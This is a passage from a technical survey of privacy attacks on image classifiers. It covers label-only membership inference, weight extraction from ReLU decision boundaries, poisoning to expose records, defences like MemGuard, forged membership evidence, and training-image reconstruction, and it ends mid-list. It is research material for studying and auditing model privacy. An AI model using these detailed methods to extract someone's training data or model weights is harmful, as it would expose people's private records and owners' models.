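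A designer can combine the two methods to get both protections. In each training step, the designer perturbs every picture, computes its parameter gradient, caps the length of that gradient and adds noise to the sum of the capped gradients. The privacy guarantee still holds as long as each picture's perturbation depends only on that picture and the current weights, because the cap limits the picture's influence however it was perturbed. The combination probably lowers accuracy, since the noise makes it harder to fit the training pictures and adversarial training already needs more data and larger networks than ordinary training.

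## 2019 onwards: manipulation as a means of extraction, and as a defence against it

The length of an adversarial perturbation can show how far a picture lies from the decision boundary. Yeom and colleagues used this distance to infer membership in the training set, and an attacker can measure it from labels alone. Other attackers work out a network's weights from the places where its boundary bends. Perturbations can also mislead membership inference. A defender can perturb confidence scores, and an outsider can perturb a picture so that it passes for a training picture. When manipulation and extraction share a technique, the same access is often enough for both. Sometimes one attack only supplies something the next one needs, which is much weaker evidence that the two need the same knowledge.

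### Membership from labels alone

Loss thresholds and shadow-model attacks normally need confidence scores. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, replaced the scores with a distance. For a two-class logistic regression the two carry the same information, because a picture's distance from the boundary is

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂ = |ln( p / (1 − p) )| / ‖w‖₂,

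where p is the confidence in the predicted label. If ‖w‖₂ is 5, a confidence of 0.95 corresponds to a distance of 0.59, and a confidence of 0.99 to a distance of 0.92. In a deep network the relation is only approximate, so the researchers had to test whether it was close enough. Their attack has three steps:

1. Submit the picture. If the label is wrong, record a distance of zero.
2. If the label is correct, run HopSkipJump to find the nearest wrongly labelled picture it can, and record the L2 distance.
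3. Guess "member" if the distance exceeds a threshold, chosen with the help of a shadow model.

Other versions of the attack need fewer queries. The attacker can add random noise to many copies of the picture and count how many the network still labels correctly. Or the attacker can shift or rotate the picture slightly and check which versions the network labels correctly. This takes three queries for rotations and 4d + 1 for shifts of d pixels.

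The table shows how often each attack was right, in per cent, when half the candidates were members.

| Attack | CIFAR-100 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Guess "member" if the label is correct | 83.5 | 53.2 |
| Confidence scores | 88.1 | 55.7 |
| Shifts or rotations | 84.6 | 53.9 |
| Distance to the boundary | 88.0 | 57.8 |
| Distance and shifts combined | 89.2 | 58.7 |

The distance attack did as well as the score attack on CIFAR-100 and slightly better on MNIST. Anyone who sees the scores also sees the label, so the score attack had at least as much information and must have left some of it unused. Most of the attacks' accuracy on CIFAR-100 came from plain overfitting. The first row implies that the network was 67 percentage points more accurate on training pictures than on others.

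Li and Zhang (2020), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, ran a similar attack without a shadow model. On their most overfitted CIFAR-10 network, the average perturbation that changed the label had an L2 length of 1.08 for members and 0.11 for non-members. To choose a threshold, their attacker makes 100 images of random pixels, which are certainly not members, and measures how far each lies from the boundary. Thresholds across a wide middle range of those distances worked about equally well.

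They also checked the pattern with randomised smoothing. The average guaranteed radius was larger for members than for non-members in 23 of 24 comparisons, though sometimes only slightly. The exception was one of the face recognition networks.

Here the two attacks use the same technique and need the same access to the model. An attacker who wants a wrong label keeps the altered picture, while one who wants to know whether the original was in the training data keeps only the size of the change. To interpret that size, the second attacker, unlike the first, must learn which sizes are typical by using a shadow model, random pictures or some other comparison.

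### Queries and false accusations

On CIFAR-10, Choquette-Choo and colleagues' distance attack, with about 2,500 queries per picture, matched a version that used the network's weights and Carlini and Wagner's attack to measure distances. Those queries cost about 25 cents per picture at $0.10 per 1,000, the price they took from Clarifai, or $6 at the $2.40 per 1,000 that Ilyas and colleagues had quoted for the same company. With fewer than 300 queries, the noise method did better than measuring the distance.

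Li and Zhang found that using more than 2,500 queries barely improved the attack on their most overfitted networks. After 131 queries, the AUC was already 0.82 on CIFAR-10 and 0.93 on CIFAR-100. HopSkipJump is still far from the smallest perturbation at that stage, but a rough estimate of the distance to the decision boundary is enough when members lie so much further from it than non-members. An attacker who wants to manipulate the classifier with an invisible change needs more queries.

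These networks were easy to attack. Choquette-Choo and colleagues ran their query comparison on networks trained on only 2,500 pictures. On Li and Zhang's most overfitted CIFAR-10 network, guessing membership from whether the predicted label was correct gave an AUC of 0.815, which implies a gap of about 63 percentage points between training and test accuracy. *OSLO* (2024), which proposes a single-query label-only attack, notes that earlier label-only attacks typically need many queries and struggle to find members at low false-positive rates. Like a single loss threshold, a single distance threshold performs poorly at those rates.

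However, narrowing the gap doesn't always reduce the leak. When Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on every shift of each picture by up to five pixels, its test accuracy rose from 49.7% to 58.7%, and the score and distance attacks became weaker. But the attack that submits shifted pictures became stronger, and did better than the score attack had done on the original network, because the network had also learned to recognise the shifted copies of its training pictures. This was close to the worst case, since the attacker's shifts exactly matched those used in training.

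### Membership through a copied model

In Li and Zhang's other attack, the attacker trains a surrogate on the target's labels for similar pictures, as Papernot and colleagues did to fool a classifier. The attacker then computes the surrogate's loss on the candidate picture and guesses "member" if it is low, without ever submitting the candidate to the target. On the most overfitted CIFAR-10 network, this gave an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.815 for checking whether the target labels the candidate correctly.

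The surrogate wasn't trained on the candidate either, so the signal must have come through the target's labels on other pictures. A training picture affects how the target labels pictures like it, and the surrogate learns some of that effect. Similar data can reveal who was in a particular training set only if the target has labelled it. As in Papernot and colleagues' attack, the attacker uses a rough copy of the model to mount a second attack, but this one doesn't require a perturbation.

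### Counting the steps

Xue, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Leaks by Adversaries*, measured how many steps an attack takes to change an image's label, instead of how much it changes the image. Their method, IMIA, needs no shadow models and guesses that an image was in the training data if the number of steps exceeds a threshold. It uses Guo and colleagues' random-direction attack when the attacker can see the model's scores, HopSkipJump when the attacker can see only labels, and projected gradient descent when the attacker has the weights.

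IMIA's clearest gain was on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, when the attacker had the model's weights. Its AUC was 96.1%, compared with 89.2% for a loss threshold and 88.4% for the distance to the decision boundary. In the other eleven combinations of network and dataset, its AUC was within about 1.5 points of the better of those two methods, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. When the attacker saw only the predicted labels, IMIA did better than the boundary distance in nine of the twelve combinations, by at most 2.8 points, and worse in the other three, by at most 0.7.

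Such small differences are unsurprising, because the number of steps roughly measures distance. The gradient attack moved each pixel value by at most 0.001 per step, so a picture further from the boundary tends to need more steps. Xue and colleagues write in their introduction that members lie "closer to the decision boundary" and therefore need more steps. This contradicts both 2020 papers and the distance attack they use for comparison, which treats *larger* distances as a sign of membership.

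IMIA was compared only with methods that don't use extra models, so the results don't show how it compares with the likelihood-ratio attack. IMIA takes much less time for a few pictures. Perturbing one picture took between 0.03 and 3.8 seconds, depending on the attacker's level of access, while training one shadow model took 30 minutes.

### Weights from the places where a network bends

An attacker needs much more than one distance to recover a network's weights. Many image classifiers use ReLU units, which leave positive values unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. A network made of such units is exactly linear except where a unit switches on or off. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) treated the network like a cipher with an unknown key and recovered the weights from measurements at these switching points.

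Suppose the network is f = 3 · max(0, 2x₁ − x₂), and the attacker knows its form but not its weights. The unit switches at (0.5, 1), where f is zero. The attacker moves an input up by 0.1, then down by 0.1, and adds the two outputs:

- moving x₁ gives 0.6 + 0 = 0.6
- moving x₂ gives 0 + 0.3 = 0.3
- moving both together gives 0.3 + 0 = 0.3.

The first two results show that the weight on x₁ is twice as large in absolute value as the weight on x₂. If the weights had the same sign, moving both inputs would have given 0.9, so the signs are opposite and the weights are in the ratio 2 to −1. The common factor doesn't matter, since doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight leaves the network's output unchanged. In a larger network, the attacker also subtracts twice the output at the switching point, which cancels the contributions of the units that don't switch there.

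To find a switching point, the attacker compares the slope of the output at two points on a line. If the slopes differ, some unit switches between them, and the attacker locates the switch by repeatedly halving the interval. After recovering the first layer, the attacker does the same for the next.

| Hidden units per layer | Inputs | Parameters | Queries | Largest error in a weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
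| 32 | 784 | 25,120 | 600,000 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 128 | 784 | 100,480 | 3.0 million | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 20, 10, 10 | 40 | 1,110 | 230,000 | 7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 40, 20 | 80 | 4,020 | 370,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹² |

The copied network takes 784 input values, the size of an MNIST digit. Making a nearly perfect copy took three million queries, about as many as Ilyas and colleagues' label-only attack needed to fool a network on one ImageNet picture. But the 79-million-parameter network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained for CIFAR-10 is nearly 800 times as large as the copied one.

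The attack also assumes unusually broad access. The attacker knows the architecture, can submit any list of numbers as an input, and reads a single output at 64-bit precision. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov considered only the reliance on ReLU-like units to be fundamental, and others have since begun to remove the remaining assumptions. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) no longer require the attacker to know the architecture. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) extends this to convolutional networks.

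### Weights from labels

An attacker who sees only labels can't detect a unit switching on or off inside a region where the label stays the same, but can detect it at the decision boundary. The boundary consists of flat pieces, and it bends where a unit switches. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) used these bends to recover the network's weights.

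In the simplest case, the unit is in the first layer and has weights w. When it switches, the gradient of the score changes by some multiple of w. By searching along the boundary, as in HopSkipJump, the attacker can find the direction perpendicular to each flat piece, which is the gradient's direction, but not the gradient's length. One bend therefore shows only that w lies in the plane containing the directions for the two pieces that meet there. A second bend caused by the same unit usually gives a different plane, and the two planes meet in a line parallel to w.

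The attacker must first work out which bends come from the same unit, and this sorting took so much computation that it limited the attack. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, report a replacement for this step that speeds up the extraction by several orders of magnitude. They tested it on fully connected networks and on LeNet-5, a small convolutional network for reading digits. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) addresses another slow step, finding the signs of the weights.

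Researchers disagree about whether the label-only attack is efficient for deep networks. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues said it takes polynomial time. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, point to units that are almost always switched on and so hardly ever cause a bend. Even one such unit can stop the attack, and ignoring it leaves a noticeable error in the copy. Finding an input that makes the unit switch becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper, so they conclude that the attack doesn't always take polynomial time.

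Label-only evasion and label-only weight extraction both involve searching for points on the decision boundary and for the direction perpendicular to it. Extraction requires exploring more of the boundary, because the attacker must find bends caused by every unit, while evasion needs only one crossing near one picture. A unit that never switches hinders extraction but not evasion, since it causes no bends. An attacker who has extracted the weights can also use the copy to compute exact input gradients for any picture and craft adversarial perturbations from them.

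### Poisoned records

Tramèr and colleagues showed in *Truth Serum* (2022) that an attacker who can tamper with the training data can make other people's records easier to identify. To find out whether a particular picture of a cat is in somebody else's share of the training data, the attacker contributes several copies of it labelled "dog". If the original is absent, the network learns to classify the picture as a dog. If the original is present, its correct label partly counteracts the copies, and the network's confidence in "cat" is noticeably higher. The attack works because the mislabelled copies make the picture an outlier, and membership inference works best on outliers.

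On CIFAR-10, eight such copies, about 0.03% of the training set, raised the true-positive rate for the chosen picture from 7% to 59% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If one candidate in a hundred was in the training set, about 86% of positive verdicts are then correct, up from about 41%. An attacker who controlled half the training data could also make inferences about everyone else's records eight times as precise, without choosing a target in advance.

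*Chameleon* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2023) uses poisoning to help attackers who see only a model's predicted labels infer whether a record was in its training set. It reports that existing label-only attacks are ineffective at low false-positive rates, and that adapting the poisoning and choosing the queries carefully gives much better results. Too little poisoning leaves the label correct whether or not the record was in the training set, and too much makes it wrong in both cases, so the attacker needs an amount at which the record's presence determines the label.

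These attacks show only that one attack can help another. The attacker must be able to add training records, and doesn't follow an input gradient or look for a small perturbation. An evasion attack, which alters a finished model's input, doesn't require adding training records, and could succeed or fail on the same network whether or not these attacks work.

### Perturbing the scores

An attacker can train a classifier to recognise members from their confidence scores, but a small change to those scores can fool it. Jia and colleagues used this in 2019 for a defence called MemGuard, which applies the technique of evasion to a short list of scores instead of thousands of pixel values. The target model's owner perturbs the scores before returning them, so that the attacker's classifier can't tell members from non-members, but keeps the highest score on the same class. For example, scores of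 0.98 for "cat", 0.01 for "dog" and 0.01 for "truck" might become 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested a version that could change the scores in any way that left the label unchanged. The table gives membership inference accuracy in per cent. The label-only attack measures distance to the decision boundary for MNIST and resistance to random noise for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Correct label only | Scores, no defence | Scores, MemGuard | Label-only attack, MemGuard |
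|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 53.2 | 55.7 | 50.0 | 57.8 |
| Texas hospital records | 73.9 | 84.0 | 50.0 | 80.3 |
| Shopping records | 67.1 | 86.1 | 50.0 | 87.4 |
| Locations visited | 72.1 | 92.6 | 50.0 | 89.2 |

MemGuard reduced the score attack to guessing but had no effect on the label-only attacks, because it leaves every label, and therefore the decision boundary, unchanged. Rounding or withholding the scores has the same weakness.

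The fourth column should have aroused suspicion even without a new attack. The altered scores still show an attacker which class is on top, and that alone gives 73.9% on the hospital records. A result of 50% therefore means the attacker ignored available information. In the original tests, the attacker had learned from shadow models without MemGuard and didn't know that the scores were altered. Choquette-Choo and colleagues call this confidence masking, by analogy with gradient masking.

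The result was similar for a defence that trains the network to fool a membership classifier. It brought the score attack to within three percentage points of guessing, but label-only attacks still did significantly better. Only training with differential privacy or with a strong penalty on large weights consistently reduced the leak, and both lowered test accuracy. To match the accuracy of an undefended network, private training needed a privacy budget above 100, which makes the formal guarantee practically meaningless. Starting from a network trained on other data considerably eased this trade-off between privacy and accuracy.

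### Pictures that pass for training pictures

People who want to know whether a company trained on their photographs may use membership inference as evidence. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker could forge that evidence by perturbing a picture that was not in the training set to make the network *more* confident in the correct label.

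The method is projected gradient descent with momentum, with the direction reversed to lower the loss and fool the membership test. The step size gradually shrinks to zero over 100 steps. This is the clearest case of a shared technique, since the same computation fools the classifier when it raises the loss.

The table gives the percentage chance that a random non-member looks more like a member than a random member does, before and after a perturbation of up to 4/255. Random guessing would give 50. Attack R compares the model's loss on a picture with the losses of models trained without that picture, and RMIA, like LiRA, uses likelihood ratios.

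| Membership test | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 36.9 → 94.5 | 10.4 → 61.4 | 44.5 → 96.2 |
| Attack R | 31.1 → 88.5 | 10.2 → 52.2 | 42.8 → 93.7 |
| RMIA | 28.3 → 35.0 | 8.1 → 31.8 | 38.9 → 56.7 |
| LiRA | 28.1 → 35.2 | 4.2 → 34.0 | 39.4 → 59.1 |

On larger photographs from ImageNet, a change of 2/255 fooled the loss-threshold attack almost completely, but the researchers didn't test the other attacks there because shadow models take so much computation to train.

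Gao and colleagues conclude that the forgery transfers well between membership tests because they all respond to confidence in the correct label. The CIFAR-10 results suggest that this transfer has a limit. The two tests that resist the forgery best, RMIA and LiRA, are also the two that use models trained *with* the picture, so they can check whether the confidence is typical of a member as well as high. Suppose LiRA's "in" curve is centred on 6 with a standard deviation of 1, and its "out" curve on 3 with a standard deviation of 2. A value of 6 gives a likelihood ratio of 6.2 in favour of membership. A value of 10, which is a confidence of 99.995%, gives only 0.31, because it is far above the centre of both curves but less unlikely under the wider "out" curve. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not test it.

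### Detecting a forged member

Gao and colleagues propose detecting forgeries by the length of the input gradient, which shrinks as the attack proceeds. In a two-class linear classifier, that length is (1 − p)‖w‖₂, where p is the confidence in the correct label, so it adds no information beyond the confidence. In a deep network, it can help separate members from forgeries that have similar confidence. Among pictures with a confidence between 0.90 and 0.95, the average length was 1.09 for true members and 0.73 for forgeries, with similar differences at higher confidence. On CIFAR-10, the detector had an AUC of 0.91 when gradients were computed from the network's weights and about 0.82 when they were estimated from scores.

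They also combined the two signals by multiplying the membership score by tanh(λ‖∂J/∂x‖), which is close to zero when the gradient is very small and close to one when it is large. With λ = 5, this raised LiRA's AUC from 0.68 to 0.79 on a CIFAR-10 test made up of half members, a quarter forgeries and a quarter ordinary non-members.

A forger who knows about the detector can try to keep the gradient large. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 as the forger gave this aim more weight. The last column gives the chance that LiRA ranks a forgery above a true member. For unaltered non-members, that chance was 28.1%.

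| Weight on the gradient | Detector's AUC | LiRA fooled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 35.2% |
| 0.05 | 0.87 | 32.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 30.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 28.8% |

Once the forgery could evade the detector, it no longer fooled LiRA. But LiRA was already hard to fool on this dataset, so testing against a loss threshold would be more informative. The published formula for the forger's objective also penalises long gradients, which would make forgeries easier to detect, whereas the reported gradients became longer. The sign is probably a misprint, but the discrepancy makes the experiment harder to check.

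The forger in these experiments had the network's weights, although Gao and colleagues expect that a forger without them could use query-based attacks instead. The forger also has to alter the picture before the auditor receives it, so the forgery fails if the auditor can obtain the original from another source.

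## 2019 onwards: how much access to parameters helps extraction

An attacker who has a network's weights can compute its labels and scores for any picture, so having the weights can't make membership inference harder. Researchers disagree about how much they help. Weights are more clearly useful for reconstructing training pictures, which one attack does from the weights alone, though only for small networks trained in a particular way. Some services publish input gradients to explain their predictions, which gives users more information than scores but less than the weights.

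### Parameter gradients as a sign of membership

In *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018) first extended earlier attacks by giving a membership classifier the outputs of every layer of the target network, as well as its final scores. This did no better than using the scores alone. Early layers detect simple features that members and non-members share, and the last layers contain roughly the same information as the scores.

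Nasr and colleagues had more success with the parameter gradient. Training moves the weights until the average gradient over the training set is close to zero, which tends to shrink the gradient for each training picture. In a network with millions of weights, each picture's gradient has millions of entries. They argued that these entries are likely to differ between members and non-members of the training set even when the predictions look alike.

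In the two-class linear classifier described earlier, the parameter gradient would give an attacker no new information, because it equals s·x and the attacker can calculate s from the picture x and its score. In a deep network, the gradient also depends on the hidden layers, so the scores aren't enough to calculate it.

The attack processes each layer's gradients with a separate small network, then combines the results with the loss, the label and the layer outputs into one membership score. The attacker can train this system on records whose membership is known. Without such records, the attacker can instead sort the candidate records into two clusters.

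The main test used a publicly available DenseNet with 82% test accuracy on CIFAR-100. Membership inference was right 54.5% of the time using the network's outputs and 74.3% using its weights, compared with 50% for guessing. Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, say this attack does not perform significantly better than a loss-based one, which is hard to reconcile with the DenseNet figures. They also note that LiRA outperforms earlier attacks that use weights. LiRA appeared three years after the DenseNet test, so the 20-point gain was measured against a weaker attack than those now available.

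Nasr and colleagues found larger leaks in federated learning, in which several parties train one network by exchanging weight updates instead of data. A participant could infer membership with 72.2% accuracy, and the central server, which sees each party's updates separately, could do so with 79.2%. The server can also change the weights to raise the loss on a candidate record. If a participant has that record, their next round of training sharply reduces the gradient on it again. This raised the server's accuracy to 82.1%, or 87.3% when it also isolated the participant from the others. These attackers see the weights many times during training, so they have more access than somebody who downloads a finished model.

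### The argument that the loss is enough

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, proved that the weights add nothing to the best possible membership test if training satisfies one condition. Write J(z; θ) for the loss on a labelled picture z. The condition is that training produces the weights θ with a probability proportional to

exp( −(1/T) Σᵢ J(zᵢ; θ) ),

where the sum runs over the training set. This is a Boltzmann distribution, which physicists use to describe a system at temperature T. Here T measures how random the training is. When T is close to zero, training almost always ends at the weights with the lowest total loss.

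Suppose the attacker wants to know whether z₁ was in the training set, and for the moment knows all the other training records. By Bayes' rule, the attacker should multiply the prior odds of membership by

Pr(θ | z₁ in the training set) / Pr(θ | z₁ not in the training set).

Adding z₁ to the training set multiplies the probability of each θ by exp(−J(z₁; θ)/T), after which all the probabilities have to be rescaled to add up to one. The losses on the other records appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel. The ratio becomes

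exp(−J(z₁; θ)/T) / average of exp(−J(z₁; θ′)/T),

where the average is over models θ′ trained without z₁. Its logarithm is

(τ − J(z₁; θ))/T, with τ = −T ln( average of exp(−J(z₁; θ′)/T) ).

The threshold τ is a kind of typical loss on z₁ among models that have never trained on it. An attacker who doesn't know the other training records averages the resulting membership probability over the possible ones. In either case, the target model's weights affect the calculation only through the model's loss on z₁, which anyone with the scores and the correct label can compute.

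Suppose that T = 1, that half the candidates are members, and that the target model's loss is 0.2 on each of two pictures, one hard and one easy. Models trained without the hard picture have a loss of 1 or 2 on it, equally often, so τ is about 1.38 and the probability of membership is about 76%. Models trained without the easy picture have a loss of 0.1 or 0.3 on it, also equally often, so τ is about 0.195 and the probability stays at about 50%.

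LiRA later also judged each record against models trained without it. If τ is the same for every record, the rule reduces to Yeom and colleagues' loss threshold. The attacker still has to estimate τ, usually with shadow models.

### Why ordinary training breaks the condition

Most networks are trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each update from a small random batch of records. Near a minimum of the loss, the batches keep pushing the weights in slightly different directions, so the weights move around the minimum without settling. Suri and colleagues used recent theory about SGD to show that, in networks trained with it, two sets of weights with the same total loss need not be equally likely, as they would be under a Boltzmann distribution.

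Gradients from different batches differ most in directions where the loss curves steeply, but training also pulls the weights back most strongly in those directions. With small steps the two effects nearly cancel, and the probability of ending at particular weights depends mainly on their *distance* from the minimum. Suppose a model has two weights, and the loss has curvature 1 along one and 25 along the other. Moving the first weight by 1 raises the loss by 0.5, and so does moving the second by 0.2. Under the Boltzmann distribution these outcomes are equally likely, but under SGD the first is much less likely because it is five times as far from the minimum.

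An attacker can't read this distance off the loss. Close to a minimum θ*, it can be calculated from

θ − θ* ≈ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ),

where ∇L is the parameter gradient of the average loss. H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which gives the rate at which each entry of that gradient changes as each weight changes.

The best test therefore compares two distances, from the target's weights to the minimum with the candidate record and to the minimum without it. Let L₀ be the loss on the n − 1 or so other training records, and define

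- v = H⁻¹ ∇L₀(θ), the displacement of the weights from the minimum without the candidate
- u = H⁻¹ ∇J(z; θ), which measures the candidate's own influence on the weights.

Including the candidate changes the displacement to v + u/n. The squared distance then changes by

‖v + u/n‖² − ‖v‖² = (1/n)(I₁ + I₂), where I₁ = ‖u‖²/n and I₂ = 2 v·u.

I₁ depends on the size of the candidate's influence, and I₂ on whether the weights lie in the direction the candidate would have moved them. If I₁ + I₂ is negative, the weights are closer to the minimum that includes the candidate, which is evidence of membership.

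For example, a model might have one weight, curvature 1 and n = 10. The weight is 0.15 above the value that minimises the loss on the other records. The candidate's gradient is −2, so training on the candidate would push the weight upwards. Then I₁ = 0.4 and I₂ = −0.6. Their sum, −0.2, is negative because the weight is closer to the minimum with the candidate (0.05 away) than to the minimum without it (0.15 away).

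Suri and colleagues built the Inverse Hessian Attack, or IHA, on this result. Apart from small terms for weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, its score is

J(z; θ)/(1 + μ) − (I₁ + I₂)/η,

where η is the step size used in training and μ is the momentum setting. The plus sign on the loss looks wrong, since a low loss normally points to membership. But I₁ + I₂ tends to grow with the loss and usually outweighs it, so a lower loss still tends to raise the score. Suri and colleagues acknowledge that their argument for this is not fully rigorous.

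The two terms work much better together than alone. On a smaller version of a dataset of shopping records, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attack using I₁ alone identified 0.09% of members and one using I₂ alone identified 0.70%, while one using their sum identified 16.65%. The reason is that if training stopped exactly at the minimum, I₂ would be −2I₁ for a member and zero for a non-member. The sum would be −I₁ for a member and +I₁ for a non-member, so a larger influence would make the two easier to tell apart.

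The theory assumes that the loss is quadratic near its minimum and isn't zero there, but many image classifiers fit their training pictures almost perfectly. It also assumes that removing one record leaves the Hessian and the minimum loss unchanged, which is least plausible for outliers, the records most exposed to membership inference. Suri and colleagues point out that a proof that the best test uses the weights doesn't show how much accuracy an attacker loses without them.

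### Results on small models

The table compares IHA with LiRA, which used 127 other models for each target. The true-positive rates are for a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Dataset | Target model | AUC: LiRA | AUC: IHA | True positives: LiRA | True positives: IHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 (shopping records) | Network with 32 hidden units | 0.644 | 0.703 | 0.98% | 7.52% |
| MNIST-Odd (odd or even digits) | Logistic regression | 0.568 | 0.542 | 0.63% | 0.51% |
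| Fashion-MNIST | Network with 6 hidden units | 0.578 | 0.594 | 0.63% | 0.89% |

IHA's advantage is large only on the shopping records. The difference in AUC on Fashion-MNIST is smaller than the reported variation between models. LiRA did better on MNIST-Odd, although Suri and colleagues had trained that model with a squared-error loss to make it fit their theory closely.

On a deeper network trained on the smaller shopping dataset, LiRA had an AUC of 0.843 and IHA had 0.691. After the researchers changed a constant that stabilises the inverse of the Hessian, IHA's AUC rose to 0.768. IHA then found 12.12% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 9.09% for LiRA. The researchers don't yet have a rule for choosing this constant before the attack.

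Computation is a more basic obstacle. The Purchase-100 network has about 22,500 weights, so its Hessian has about 500 million entries. The Hessian of Bartoldson and colleagues' 79-million-parameter CIFAR-10 network would have about 6 × 10¹⁵ entries. An approximation avoids storing the full Hessian, but it took 85 seconds per record even on the Purchase-100 network.

### Knowing every other training record

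IHA needs the gradient of the loss on all the other training records, so the attacker has to know those records. The table gives the results on the smaller shopping dataset when the attacker knew only some of these records.

| Share of the other records known | AUC | True positives at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.791 | 19.09% |
| 90% | 0.733 | 4.17% |
| 80% | 0.692 | 1.59% |
| 40% | 0.607 | 0.28% |
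| 20% | 0.577 | 0.11% |

LiRA, which doesn't need any of these records, had an AUC of 0.743 on the same kind of network and found 2.79% of members. An attacker with the weights and 80% of the other training records would therefore have done better with LiRA.

Suri and colleagues tested how much of IHA's advantage comes from the model's weights and how much from knowing the other training records. They ran attacks that use all the other records but only the model's loss. One of these trains 100 models on exactly those records and compares their loss on the target record with the attacked model's loss. Its AUC was 0.737, compared with 0.791 for IHA, and they concluded that most of IHA's advantage comes from the weights.

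The comparison is weaker than it looks. In the same experiment, ordinary LiRA scored 0.767 without knowing the other records, and a version adapted to use them scored only 0.633. Extra information can't reduce what a well-designed attack could achieve, so these loss-based attacks must have used it badly. A fairer control would train models on all the known records, with and without the candidate.

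Suri and colleagues present IHA mainly as a tool for auditors. A company that tests its own model has the weights and the training records, and with IHA it doesn't have to set data aside to train other models. IHA takes about one hour to test 1,000 records, and LiRA takes about three. The two attacks also find different records. At a false-positive rate of about 30%, each found nearly two thirds of the members, but they classified only 43.6% of the members the same way. If their results had been independent, they would have matched on about 54%, so an audit that used only one of the attacks would miss many exposed records.

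### Probing the hidden layers

A more recent attack, *LeakBoost* (Taub, Grabovski and colleagues, 2026), starts from random noise and uses the input gradient to make the noise produce nearly the same hidden-layer activations as the candidate picture. It then gives the resulting image to GLiR, an existing membership test that checks whether a picture's parameter gradient looks more typical of members or of non-members.

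The table compares results on CIFAR-10 with those of the best of four other attacks that use the weights. The true-positive rates are again at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Target network | AUC: best other attack | AUC: LeakBoost | True positives: best other attack | True positives: LeakBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-4 (small vision transformer) | 0.534 | 0.811 | 0.14% | 2.39% |
| AlexNet | 0.578 | 0.885 | 0.13% | 3.05% |
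| DenseNet | 0.558 | 0.546 | 0.15% | 0.37% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.586 | 0.530 | 0.13% | 0.08% |

LeakBoost greatly improved the attack on two networks and did little or nothing on the others. It also helped only GLiR. Giving the altered images to the other three membership tests barely changed their results and often made them worse.

One of those tests measures the size of the adversarial perturbation needed to change the label. With full access to the weights, the test had an AUC between 0.50 and 0.57 on CIFAR-10, far below the values Li and Zhang found on heavily overfitted networks. The training here used early stopping and data augmentation, which both reduce overfitting.

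Taub and colleagues did not test LiRA, so their results don't show that the weights give an advantage over scores. They also chose LeakBoost's settings for each target using 2,000 known members and 2,000 known non-members. The attacker they describe knows none of the training set and would have to choose the settings another way, perhaps on shadow models. The choice matters because on ViT-4 the signal was strongest after 80 optimisation steps and had almost disappeared after 200.

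### Training pictures from weights

Membership inference starts with a candidate record, but *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (Haim, Yehudai and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker can sometimes recover training images from the weights without candidates or queries.

Their attack applies to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a positive constant multiplies every score by a fixed power of that constant. ReLU networks have this property if they have no connections that skip layers and no added constants after the first layer. Once such a network labels every training picture correctly, training can keep lowering the loss by making the weights larger, so what matters is their direction. Earlier theorists had proved that, for two classes and very small training steps, this direction approaches a stationary point of the problem

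minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ Φ(xᵢ; θ) ≥ 1 for every training picture,

where Φ is the network's score and yᵢ is +1 or −1. At such a point, after suitable scaling,

θ = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ ∂Φ(xᵢ; θ)/∂θ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0.

The weights are a weighted sum of gradients, one for each training picture. Each picture's coefficient λᵢ is zero unless the picture is on the margin, meaning that yᵢΦ(xᵢ; θ) is exactly 1.

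This closely resembles a support vector machine. If the score is linear, Φ = θ·x, its gradient with respect to θ is the picture itself, and the equation becomes w = Σᵢ λᵢyᵢxᵢ, the formula for a linear SVM. In both cases, only the training examples whose scores are closest to the boundary affect the result.

The weights of a linear model still don't reveal its training records, because different training sets can give the same sum. The weights (1, 0) could come from the pictures (1, 0) and (−1, 0), labelled +1 and −1, or from (1, 1) and (−1, 1) with the same labels. A large network gives many more equations, because the equation above must hold for each weight. The networks in the main experiments have two hidden layers of 1,000 units, which gives about 4.1 million weights for CIFAR-10 pictures, while 500 training pictures contain about 1.5 million pixel values. Having more equations than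 unknowns doesn't guarantee a single solution, but it makes recovery plausible.

The attack has three steps:

1. Create at least twice as many random images as there are training pictures, and label half of them +1 and half −1.
2. Choose random coefficients λᵢ for them.
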